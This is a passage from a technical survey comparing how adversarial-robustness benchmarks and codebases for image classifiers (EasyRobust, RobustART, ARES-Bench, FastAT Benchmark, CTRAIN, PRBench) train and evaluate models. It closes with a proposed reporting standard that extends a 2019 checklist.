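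The table also leaves out the largest models to make the comparison fairer. One of them, XCiT-L12 from Debenedetti and colleagues, would have ranked first with 47.60%, ahead of Swin-B. XCiT-L12 has 104 million parameters and Swin-B about 85 million, so the cut-off between them is hard to justify.

### Two checks against older models

Mao and colleagues compare their EasyRobust ResNet-50 with one they attribute to "robustness", an older training library. The two models score 34.9% and 34.96% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images in 5,000. EasyRobust's model is 1.1 points more accurate on clean images. The close agreement between separate codebases suggests that EasyRobust's convolutional recipe has no serious bug.

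The closeness of the two scores is weaker evidence that ResNet-50 has a settled score. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested three adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the same 1,000 images. The study's own model scored 34.1%, one by Salman and colleagues scored 36.9%, and one from the "robustness" library scored 30.9%. The older model in EasyRobust's table is probably the one by Salman and colleagues, because its clean accuracy is closer to that model's than to the library model's, and because Debenedetti and colleagues credit Salman's team with another network that the table lists under "robustness". If Mao and colleagues had used the library's own checkpoint, the two scores would probably have been several points apart.

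The second comparison uses ViT-S/16. EasyRobust's version scores 39.20%, and one by Bai and colleagues scores 35.50%. Debenedetti and colleagues list the Bai model as DeiT-S, another name for this architecture. They also trained two more versions, and Liu and colleagues trained a fifth.

| Recipe for ViT-S or DeiT-S | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti, heavy augmentation | 66.30% | 32.70% |
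| Bai, augmentation that grows during training | 66.50% | 35.50% |
| Debenedetti, light recipe | 66.80% | 37.90% |
| EasyRobust, 300 epochs | 66.43% | 39.20% |
| Liu, 1,000 test images | 70.7% | 43.7% |

Across the first four rows, clean accuracy varies by half a point and robust accuracy by 6.5 points. A team that compared its training code with someone else's by clean accuracy alone would count all four as successful reproductions.

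The last row comes from an easier test sample. Liu and colleagues also tested four released models with known scores on RobustBench's 5,000 images, and the models scored 1.3 to 3.6 points higher on the smaller sample. Their clean accuracy there was also about 1 point above their result on the full validation set. The fifth recipe would probably still come first after a correction of that size.

The recipe behind EasyRobust's transformers is unclear. Debenedetti and colleagues, who e-mailed the EasyRobust team in 2022, report that ViT-S was trained with the full heavy augmentation, while the Swin models had only light augmentation plus a small amount of colour noise. The 2025 paper reports the same scores for the Swin models but describes one recipe for all transformers, with Mixup and CutMix but without RandAugment and CutOut. Anyone who retrains these models from the paper may therefore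 not be following the recipe used for the released weights.

### Recipes tuned for clean accuracy

timm's recipes aim for high clean accuracy, and several teams found that such recipes can fail under attack. Tang and colleagues could not get ViT-B/16 to converge when they combined standard PGD training with its best clean recipe. Bai and colleagues saw DeiT-S collapse under heavy augmentation. Debenedetti and colleagues did manage to train it that way, and suspect that their longer learning-rate warm-up, 10 epochs instead of 5, made the difference.

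Debenedetti and colleagues compared the usual heavy training recipe with their light one, with and without adversarial training, on four architectures. These included ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and PoolFormer, a transformer variant that replaces attention with averaging.

| Network | Ordinary training, heavy | Ordinary training, light | AutoAttack, heavy | AutoAttack, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
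| XCiT-S12 | 80.53% | 78.96% | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | 74.61% | 73.38% | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87% | 77.70% | 0.08% | 44.44% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84% | 75.74% | 34.08% | 34.72% |

Without adversarial training, the heavy recipe gives higher clean accuracy in every case (first two columns), but the light recipe is always more accurate under attack. For XCiT-S12, lighter augmentation accounts for 9.4 points of the gain, higher weight decay for 3.0 and the gradual increase in ε for 0.7.

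The ranking of architectures also changes. ConvNeXt-T fails completely with the heavy recipe but beats the transformers of similar size with the light one. PoolFormer-M12 became unstable at the light recipe's weight decay of 0.5, so Debenedetti and colleagues kept the old value of 0.05 for it. Without that exception, PoolFormer would have looked much worse than it is.

Heavier augmentation can be better, however. Liu and colleagues started with a Swin-S trained without augmentation and added one technique at a time. RandAugment raised the model's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.7% to 49.7%, and Mixup then raised it to 54.9%. Label smoothing and weight averaging added another 0.5 and 0.2 points, or only five and two images out of 1,000. Increasing the weight decay from 0 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

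These results conflict with those of Debenedetti and colleagues, who found that Mixup alone slightly lowered the robustness of a very small XCiT and that transformers needed more weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained a much larger network, with three PGD steps instead of one FGSM step. Large networks overfit more easily, so they may benefit more from augmentation. Training length may matter too. If EasyRobust's ViT-S really had heavy augmentation, 300 epochs were enough for it to become more robust than a model trained with the light recipe for 110. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

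### One recipe for all, or the best for each

Tang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues disagree about what a fair comparison of architectures requires. Tang and colleagues' benchmark, RobustART, trains all 49 of its standard architectures for 100 epochs with the same augmentation and schedule. Only the optimiser differs. Convolutional networks use SGD, while transformers and MLP-Mixers (networks without convolutions or attention) use AdamW because they fail to train with SGD. RobustART runs on PyTorch and uses the attack libraries Foolbox and ART.

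Under these aligned settings, Tang and colleagues found that transformers resisted attacks better than convolutional networks but handled natural noise less well. They argue that earlier studies disagreed because they trained transformers with heavy augmentation and convolutional networks with none. The finding applies to ordinary training and very small changes to the image. ViT-B/16 kept 22% robustness at ε = 0.5/255 but less than 0.1% at 2/255, and some transformers and convolutional networks swapped rank at 2/255.

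RobustART's scores are not robust accuracies either, but 1 minus the attack's success rate, which seems to ignore images that the network already gets wrong. One ViT-B/16 has 75.8% robustness and 74.7% clean accuracy, whereas robust accuracy as most papers define it cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Liu and colleagues object that aligned settings leave every model below its best. Results from Tang and colleagues support this objection. In ordinary training, ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 66.7% with the aligned recipe and 75.1% with its own preferred recipe. ResNet-50 reaches 76.3% with the aligned recipe, which closely resembles the usual one for ResNets and so is hardly neutral. Even the choice of optimiser can favour one convolutional network over another. AdamW lowered the robustness of ResNets but raised the accuracy under PGD of MobileNetV3, a network for phones, from 11.4% to 21.6%.

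ARES-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, instead lets training recipes vary and aims for strong models. It covers 55 ImageNet models and comes with its own platform, ARES. It tests all models on the same images and fixes the training attack (three PGD steps at ε = 4/255) for the networks that the team trained adversarially. Each row of the following table compares networks of similar size.

| Size | Swin (transformer) | ConvNeXt (convolutional) |
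|---|---|---|
| Small | 55.6% | 54.3% |
| Base | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| Large | 62.3% | 60.1% |

Swin leads ConvNeXt by 0.5 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 22 images. Both models are far ahead of the team's ResNet-152, at 46.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that modern design features matter more than attention. They name larger convolution kernels, fewer activation and normalisation layers, and cutting the image into patches. The narrow gap between Swin and ConvNeXt supports this, although the study does not test those features one by one.

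Aligned settings show how architectures respond to one recipe, while tuned settings show the best result anyone has achieved with each architecture. But tuned settings favor architectures that people have tuned for longer. A stronger design would give every architecture the same budget for tuning its own recipe. None of these projects does that, mainly because adversarial training on ImageNet takes so much compute.

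### MAIR and comparisons on CIFAR-10

*MAIR* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) is a PyTorch framework for comparing training methods on a fixed architecture. It does not use timm's training script. Its trainers share settings for optimiser, schedule and epochs, and they cover PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) can be added to any of them. A wrapper around the network handles evaluation. During training, MAIR measures PGD accuracy on validation images and keeps the best checkpoint, using clean accuracy to break near-ties.

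The published results cover only ResNet-18 and two wide residual networks, so they have no bearing on transformers. These are the figures for WRN-28-10:

| Method | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP | AutoAttack with AWP and extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 56.00% | 52.05% | 54.30% | 58.14% |
| TRADES | 56.81% | 52.81% | 55.85% | 57.44% |
| MART | 57.69% | 51.29% | 54.46% | 56.54% |

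Without AWP, MART has the highest PGD-10 accuracy in eight of nine settings across the three networks, but in seven of those eight it has the lowest AutoAttack accuracy. In the ninth setting it scored 10.00% on both, no better than guessing, so that run must have failed. TRADES beats PGD-AT on all three networks without extra data and loses to it with extra data, though by only 0.06 points on ResNet-18.

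Users can easily adopt a default without noticing. MAIR's quick-start example, for instance, sets SGD's learning rate to 0.1 and momentum to 0.9 but leaves out weight decay, which defaults to zero in PyTorch. A user who copies the example probably trains without weight decay, and omitting it lowered accuracy by 5 points in the tests by Gowal and colleagues.

The projects compare as follows.

| Project | Code | Held fixed | Transformers and convolutional networks |
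|---|---|---|---|
| EasyRobust | timm | One recipe per family | Transformers lead, after longer training |
| Light recipe | timm's training script | Recipe and epochs, with one exception | ConvNeXt-T beats transformers of similar size |
| ARES-Bench | Own platform | Training attack and test images | Swin slightly ahead of ConvNeXt |
| RobustART | Own framework | Augmentation, schedule and epochs | Transformers ahead at tiny ε, without adversarial training |
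| MAIR | Own framework | Trainer settings | No transformers |

### Library versions and maintenance

A new release of timm can change the behaviour of code that depends on it. Hugging Face's *Changelog* reports that version 1.0.21 ignored the starting values users had chosen for LayerScale, a set of learned factors that multiply the output of each transformer block. These factors often start very small in deep networks to keep early training stable. Version 1.0.22 fixed the bug in November 2025, but a network trained from scratch with version 1.0.21 could have started from the wrong values without any warning.

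Other changes are just as easy to miss. Version 1.0.25 corrected a mix-up between two bias settings in one kind of transformer block. According to Hugging Face's release notes (2026), the mix-up affected none of timm's own trained models but could affect other projects. In November 2026, *PyTorch Image Models* fixed how it grouped layers for layer-wise learning rates, which people use mainly for fine-tuning. The fix covers several architectures, including some vision transformers, so the same fine-tuning command may now produce a different network.

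Hugging Face's *Scripts* page warns that nobody has fully tested all combinations of the training script's options, and the installable package does not include the script. Teams therefore tend to copy it into their own projects, where it stays the same while the library keeps changing.

Of these projects, only timm is clearly still in active development. Its latest release, 1.0.31, came out in November 2026. EasyRobust's version 0.2.0 came out in September 2022, and the 2025 paper still gives that version. The last news item in EasyRobust's repository dates from April 2024. RepositoryStats' *dedeswim/vits-robustness-torch* page lists only one release of the light recipe's code, from May 2022. That code relies on an experimental branch of timm, which Debenedetti and colleagues warned might disappear. MAIR is a small project with 46 commits.

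An older framework installed today may run on a different version of timm from the one it was developed with. RVT, a transformer in EasyRobust's repository, was written for timm 0.3.2. Installing the original version is the safest way to reproduce an old result, but it brings back any bugs that timm has fixed since.

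## Comparing methods inside one codebase

Frameworks such as EasyRobust share training code, but the models in their tables can still differ in training length, augmentation and weight averaging. The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao released in April 2026, allows much less variation. It covers "fast" adversarial training methods, which try to match ordinary adversarial training (PGD-AT) with less computing. Pan and Yao rewrote 19 of these methods in one codebase and added PGD-AT with and without weight averaging, for a total of 21 entries. Every method trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the closely related PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, with three random seeds and no extra images. One settings file holds the recipe all methods share, and a second holds each method's own settings.

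### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is slow because PGD needs a new gradient for each step. With ten steps, every weight update takes eleven forward and backward passes. Single-step training replaces PGD with one large step, so an update takes only two passes. The simplest version, FGSM-AT, trains on FGSM examples. Later methods add random noise before the step (FGSM-RS and N-FGSM), start from information saved earlier in training (FGSM-PGI), or penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images (NU-AT).

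Single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even rises. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy declines gradually.

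*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a follow-up by Pan, describes one such collapse. PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch of FGSM-AT. More frequent checkpoints showed that the fall took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. At the same time, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, and accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%. The network had learned to mask its gradients, so the training attack no longer produced harmful examples.

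*SORA* reports that one collapsed network, trained at ε = 8/255, had high accuracy against a single-step attack of size 6/255 but much lower accuracy against one of size 2/255. The network had adapted to perturbations of about the size used in training and had become vulnerable to smaller ones.

### What the benchmark found

The next table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, with standard deviations over the three runs for AutoAttack.

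| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 min |
| NU-AT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 44 min |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 30 min |
| PGD-AT | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 min |
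| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 35 min |
| FGSM-AT | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 min |

The best single-step methods come within 0.4 to 0.6 points of PGD-AT with weight averaging and train in about 40% of the time. FGSM-RS-CS scores almost 2 points below the same baseline but trains in about a quarter of the time.

Some "fast" methods need a lot of training time or memory on larger images. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign, which penalises changes in the gradient between nearby inputs, took 10 hours to train, compared with 7.9 hours for PGD-AT. On the same dataset, FGSM-PGI used 18.6 GB of graphics memory, four times as much as LIET, and had slightly lower robust accuracy.

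### The choice of baseline

Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or exceed PGD-AT with a fraction of the computation. On CIFAR-10, the result depends on which PGD-AT entry they are compared with. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods score higher than the entry without weight averaging (one by only 0.01 points), but none scores higher than the entry with it.

The paper also states that weight averaging is applied to all methods, so it gives none of them an advantage. The table contradicts this for plain PGD-AT, which uses 0.08 to 0.09 GB less memory than the averaged version on every dataset, as expected if it keeps no second copy of the weights. FGSM-AT uses as much memory as the averaged version, so the fast methods probably do use averaging. The fair comparison is therefore with the averaged version of PGD-AT, at 50.49%.

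Plain PGD-AT also looks weak compared with a published result from outside the benchmark. It scores 48.35% under PGD-10, whereas Pang and colleagues reached 53.58% with the same architecture and their default recipe. The benchmark's smooth learning-rate schedule may explain part of the gap, since a smooth schedule also did worse in Gowal and colleagues' tests.

Even when every method has weight averaging, some benefit more than others. The follow-up examined 11 CIFAR-10 benchmark runs that suffered catastrophic overfitting. In seven, the averaged weights never collapsed, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the ordinary weights. Averaging thus gives methods prone to collapse a protection that stable methods don't need. Choosing the checkpoint on held-out images also helps unstable methods, because it can select one from before the collapse. FGSM-AT collapsed at around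 epoch 20 of 100 in all three of the follow-up's runs, yet it scores 37.28% in the benchmark.

### Rankings that change with the attack or dataset

SSAT beats plain PGD-AT by 5.2 points under PGD-50 but loses to it by 6.0 under AutoAttack. PGD-50 is therefore not enough to rank these methods, even when every network is trained with the same code and recipe.

ELLE's unstable AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 (32.46% ± 25.27) point to a failure that is harder to detect. If two of the three runs scored similarly, they must have reached about 47% and the third about 3%. The same calculation for PGD-50 gives about 52% for the two good runs and 37% for the bad one. The failed network still looked fairly robust under PGD, so a benchmark that selects checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy could easily keep it.

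Pan and Yao write that the relative rankings are broadly preserved across datasets. NU-AT is an exception. It has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any fast method on CIFAR-10, but the lowest on CIFAR-100 (14.41%) and the lowest in the paper's Tiny ImageNet table (10.20%). That table omits one method, N-AAER, which averages 8.74% in the follow-up, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points.

For the 20 methods with results on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two datasets is only 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order. Four methods cause most of the disagreement. NU-AT drops from 2nd on CIFAR-10 to 20th on Tiny ImageNet, GAT from 8th to 18th and FGSM-PCO from 10th to 19th, while ELLE rises from 20th to 7th. Without these four the correlation is 0.94, so the other 16 methods keep nearly the same order, although leaving out the worst cases always improves a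 correlation. A method that does well on CIFAR-10 usually does well on Tiny ImageNet too, but there is a substantial risk of a large drop.

On Tiny ImageNet, LIET scores 19.88% ± 0.09 and PGD-AT with weight averaging scores 19.77% ± 0.16. Pan and Yao write that LIET surpasses PGD-AT in less than half the time, but the 0.11-point gap has a standard error of about 0.11 points, so it could easily be chance. Equal robustness at 40% of the training time would still be a useful result.

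### One recipe or equal tuning

NU-AT's results raise the main dispute about benchmarks of this kind, which is whether to train every method with one fixed recipe or tune each method separately with the same tuning budget. A fixed recipe shows how methods compare under one set of conditions, but those conditions may suit some methods better than others.

The follow-up suggests that NU-AT may have collapsed because of a poor setting rather than a flaw in the method. Pan's new method, like NU-AT, penalizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix containing the differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images across a batch. A penalty weight of 4.0 worked well on CIFAR-10 but gave only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Lowering the weight to 1.25 and adjusting a second penalty raised the CIFAR-100 result to 27.15%, slightly above PGD-AT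 with weight averaging (26.90%). Pan did not retune NU-AT itself, so it is uncertain how much NU-AT would recover.

The same paper shows how a shared benchmark can become unfair once people build on it. Pan compares the new method with the benchmark's released results without retraining the older methods, which saves a lot of computing and keeps the protocol constant. But Pan tuned the new method's penalty weights for each dataset, while NU-AT and the others kept the benchmark's settings. The new method beats LIET, the best older fast method on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, by 0.51 points on the first and 0.59 on the second. Those gaps are larger than seed noise, but tuning LIET in the same way might close them.

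*SORA* argues against tuning fast training methods for each dataset, because the search can use up the computation they are meant to save before the final run. The paper therefore keeps each method's settings constant across datasets, using the best published configuration for the older methods. With these settings, AutoAttack accuracy on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, is 1.90% for N-FGSM, 1.89% for AAER and 35.54% for SORA. A search found no settings that worked well for the older methods on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

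A benchmark should count sensitivity to settings as a drawback, but this test probably favours SORA. Other teams had chosen the older methods' settings for other datasets, whereas SORA's developers used PathMNIST to test each part of their design.

Fixed recipes also differ between papers. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) trains all its methods under identical settings, with the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size as the FastAT Benchmark. But it trains for 110 epochs instead of 100, cuts the learning rate in steps instead of smoothly, and uses ResNet-18 for Tiny ImageNet too. It reports both the best and the final epoch, which makes a late collapse visible. The comparisons within each paper are fair, but scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

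### Equal tuning in certified training

Researchers in a related field, certified training, have tried equal tuning on a large scale. Certified training makes it easier to prove that no change to an image within ε can alter the network's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have such a proof. Certified training often uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of values that each signal in the network could take if every pixel varied by up to ε.

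Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four such methods using their own library, CTRAIN. They gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark, in three searches of 100. An optimiser used the results so far to choose the next settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the method's own parameters.

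Raising certified accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy, so they kept every configuration that no other configuration beat on both measures (the Pareto front), rather than looking for a single best result. This avoids comparing one method tuned for clean accuracy with another tuned for certified accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the table compares results from the original papers, or from later improved versions, with similar points on the new fronts.

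| Method | Published clean | Published certified | Tuned clean | Tuned certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 76.78% | 59.86% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 79.95% | 63.99% |

Tuning helped the older methods most. CROWN-IBP gained 5.9 points of certified accuracy and MTL-IBP only 0.8, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 9.3 points to 4.1. Some of CROWN-IBP's gain may instead come from the network and training schedule, which were different in its published result. At 8/255 the methods are even closer. Tuned IBP reaches 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, and one tuned MTL-IBP network reaches 54.18% and 35.27%. Much of the apparent progress since IBP therefore came from better tuning of the newer methods.

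A setting that later papers had dropped explains part of the older methods' gain. IBP mixes two losses, one for clean images and one computed from the proven bounds:

$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{verified}}$$

The original method gradually lowered κ from 1 to 0, so that the network first learned to classify and then to support proofs. Later work treated this transition as unnecessary. In the new study, κ was among the most important settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and the best configurations often kept κ higher and spent more epochs on the transition.

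Equal budgets can still favor methods with fewer settings. SABR and MTL-IBP also train against PGD examples, so they have more settings to search with the same 300 runs. Kaulen and colleagues found that 50 runs per search often gave good results, but the fronts kept improving until all 100 had finished. The newer methods may therefore be further from their best results than the older ones.

Tuning also creates many chances to pick settings that scored well by luck. The team chose settings by test-set performance, as is customary in this field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning, the results were worse in nearly every case, and they concluded that earlier published scores were inflated. Training on fewer images could also lower accuracy, so the difference may overstate the inflation.

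The team trained each configuration only once during the search. When it retrained the winners with three seeds, some were no longer on the front. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and the team treats smaller improvements over earlier work as insignificant.

The computing time explains why Pan and Yao did not tune every method this way. Running each of their 19 fast methods once on CIFAR-10 takes about 13.5 hours in total, so 300 runs of each would take about 4,000 hours, or more than five months on one graphics card. A smaller search, with 20 runs of each, would take 11 days and could still show whether a method like NU-AT fails because of one badly chosen setting.

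### Equal computing time for 40 pretrained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) limits tuning by time instead of by number of runs. It fine-tunes 40 existing networks, pretrained on large datasets, for adversarial robustness on six small ones. With two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three ways of fine-tuning, this gives 1,440 configurations. Each configuration got 140 minutes for tuning its learning rates, weight decay and schedule.

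The networks have between 5 million and 90 million parameters, so equal time gives the small ones many more trials. An equal number of trials would give the large ones far more computing time. The study treats both rules as valid but uses equal time because practitioners usually have a limited computing budget.

Each configuration was scored on clean images, under three kinds of adversarial attack, and on images with common damage such as noise and blur. The top-scoring configuration was ConvNeXt-Base, a large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet) and fine-tuned with TRADES. Large networks did best overall even though they had fewer tuning trials, so extra tuning cannot explain their lead.

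The best pretraining depended on how much fine-tuning followed. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places both when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs and when it changed only the final layer. With 50 epochs of full-network fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth. A benchmark with a single training length would have shown only one of these outcomes.

TRADES raises the question of whether tuning a method should include the parameters specific to it. The study fixed the TRADES penalty weight at 1, reasoning that plain adversarial training has no such parameter and that tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage. But in the original TRADES experiments, raising this weight from 1 to 6 added 7.5 points of robust accuracy. TRADES still won overall, so the restriction does not threaten the result, but it would have been a serious problem if TRADES had lost.

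The study also recommends fine-tuning adversarially pretrained networks with a different loss from the one used in pretraining, because configurations that switched losses gave the best result on five of the six datasets. All these networks were pretrained with plain adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which was the better loss overall. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of switching from the benefit of TRADES.

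The tuning was also noisy on the smallest datasets. The search scored each trial by its loss on a quarter of the validation images, or only 63 images for the satellite dataset.

### PRBench and the choice of denominator

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a shared codebase to compare training methods under random changes to images as well as attacks. It covered 229 models trained with 13 methods, using ten architectures and seven datasets. Its main measure, probabilistic robustness, is the probability that a model still labels an image correctly after a random change of limited size. This is less strict than robust accuracy, which depends on the worst possible change.

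These are some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness for uniform noise of up to 0.03 and 0.12 per pixel value (0.03 is close to 8/255).

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | about 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| PGD-AT | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
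| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free" and mostly beats methods designed for that purpose. But they measure probabilistic robustness only on images that the model labels correctly without noise. PGD-AT's score of 99.63% therefore applies to 83.83% of the test images, while the score of 99.12% for training with noise applies to 94.17%.

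Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate share of all test images that stay correct. With noise of 0.03, this is 93.3% for the model trained on noise and 83.5% for PGD-AT, which reverses their order. With noise of 0.12, PGD-AT is ahead, with 79.5% against 66.4%. Adversarial training is better against strong noise, but against weak noise its lower clean accuracy outweighs the benefit.

PRBench deliberately excludes misclassified images from the denominator. An earlier codebase had included them when measuring probabilistic robustness. PRBench treats this as a mistake, because a model should get no credit for consistently giving the same wrong answer. Counting those images as failures would also have solved the problem, and it would have kept the test set identical for every model, as robust accuracy does.

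PRBench also shows that shared code lets researchers combine parts of different methods. PGD-AT and TRADES differ in both the loss that guides the training attack and the loss that trains the network. PRBench tests a hybrid, KL-PGD, that uses the TRADES attack and the PGD-AT training loss. Compared with PGD-AT, KL-PGD raised clean accuracy from 83.83% to 87.55% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 46.34% to 44.77%. TRADES reached 48.99% AutoAttack accuracy, so its lead over PGD-AT in robust accuracy seems to come from the training loss and not from the attack.

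### What shared code can and cannot control

When two methods share a data loader, network, attack and test set, none of these can explain a gap in their results. A shared codebase also makes it easy to repeat every method with several seeds. However, someone has to rewrite each method for the codebase and may introduce errors, so the method may not work as its inventors intended.

CTRAIN is the only one of these projects with a direct check of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in their library and compared the scores. At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP had 80.04% clean accuracy (80.11% published) and 50.09% certified accuracy under a quick form of verification (51.35% published). At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 32.33% (34.64% published). The team calls the differences negligible, but the 2.31-point gap at 8/255 is well above its own threshold of 0.5 points. CTRAIN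 scored lower in these cases, so the library itself is unlikely to explain the gains from tuning.

The same check would be valuable for the FastAT Benchmark, partly because four of its 19 fast methods, including LIET, come from Pan and collaborators. The results show no obvious favouritism, since another team's method, NU-AT, leads the fast methods on CIFAR-10. But researchers usually know their own methods better than their rivals', so they may choose better settings for their own without meaning to.

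Shared code also does not produce scores that hold elsewhere. PGD-AT with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 46.34% in PRBench, and 44.33% or 50.49% in the FastAT Benchmark, depending on weight averaging. This 6-point spread is larger than the gap between plain PGD-AT and FGSM-PCO, the ninth-ranked fast method. A new method is comparable with the entries in one of these tables only if it is trained with that benchmark's code and recipe.

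## What a report of adversarial accuracy should contain

A robust accuracy score means little unless the paper also states how the model was trained and tested, because the code and training recipe can change the score by several points. The best-known reporting guidance, the 2019 checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by Carlini and colleagues, covers attacks thoroughly but includes almost nothing on training.

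### The 2019 checklist

The checklist has 25 items, the first of which is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues sort them roughly by importance:

- **Severe flaws** can invalidate a claim altogether. To avoid them, a paper needs a precise threat model, adaptive attacks, released code and weights, clean accuracy, basic sanity tests, a plot of attack success against ε, and a full description of the attacks.
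- **Common pitfalls** apply to many defences but not all. These items ask for varied attacks, including some without gradients, and for proof that the attacks have converged. They also ask authors to quote earlier defences at the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, not at the published one.
- **Special cases** include provable bounds, removing parts of a defence one at a time, and trying any new attack on models known to be weak.

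Some of the advice can be applied directly. For example, doubling the number of attack steps should not cause the model to misclassify more images. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy them all, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, does not satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues also planned to keep updating the list, but the changelog in a copy of their repository has only two entries, both from the first days after release.

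No item covers the training recipe, the number of seeds, the tuning budget or the size of the test sample. Readers can learn about training only from the released code. These omissions made sense in 2019, when the usual problem was a defence that failed completely under a better attack. Now that many new methods claim gains of a percentage point or less, differences in training matter much more.

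Some papers now address the checklist by running AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the list and runs AutoAttack at several values of ε on 1,024 validation images. This is reasonable for a privacy study that proposes no defence. A paper that proposes a defence may also need an adaptive attack, and it needs more images to detect small gains.

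### A fuller standard

The next two tables extend the checklist to cover training. The last column shows whether the 2019 list already asks for each item.

| How the model was made | Why it matters | Minimum to report | In the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 to WRN-70-16 added 6.5 to 7.6 points | Exact name, size and any changes | Only through code |
| Training data | Generated images added up to 9 points | Source and number of all images, including the generator's own training data | Only through code |
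| Training recipe | Weight decay alone moved AutoAttack accuracy by up to 5.8 points | A settings file for every method | Only through code |
| Tuning budget | Tuning raised one older certified method by 5.9 points | Number of runs per method, baselines included, and the images used to choose | No |
| Training cost | Five times more training added 2.8 points to a transformer | Epochs, hardware and hours | No |
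| Checkpoint rule | Best and last checkpoints differed by 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 | The rule, the held-out images and the last checkpoint's score | No |
| Seeds | Some methods fail on some seeds | Number of runs, mean and standard deviation | No |

| How the model was tested | Why it matters | Minimum to report | In the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Using 0.031 for 8/255 adds about 0.3 points | Goal, knowledge, norm, exact ε and pixel range | Yes |
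| Preprocessing | Attacking normalised pixels can cut the budget to a quarter | Resizing, cropping and where normalisation happens | Partly |
| Test sample | 1,000 images give a margin of ±3.1 points | Number of images and how to find the same ones | No |
| Clean accuracy | Robust models usually lose accuracy on unaltered images | Clean accuracy, with an ordinary model for comparison | Without the ordinary model |
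| Attack | One method scored 51% under PGD-50 and 38% under AutoAttack | Name, code version and all settings | Yes |
| Adaptive attack | Tailored attacks exposed errors of up to 11 points | What the team tried, or why none was needed | Yes |
| Sanity checks | Buggy attacks can produce impossible scores | One weaker attack, one longer one, one without gradients, and one at very large ε | Yes |
| Code and weights | Papers rarely describe every detail | The version behind the published figures | Yes |

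A report need only describe its preprocessing clearly, and teams need not all preprocess images the same way. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues let each model use its own resolution and cropping, which they treat as design choices like the architecture. However, they fix the 5,000 test images and publish the list.

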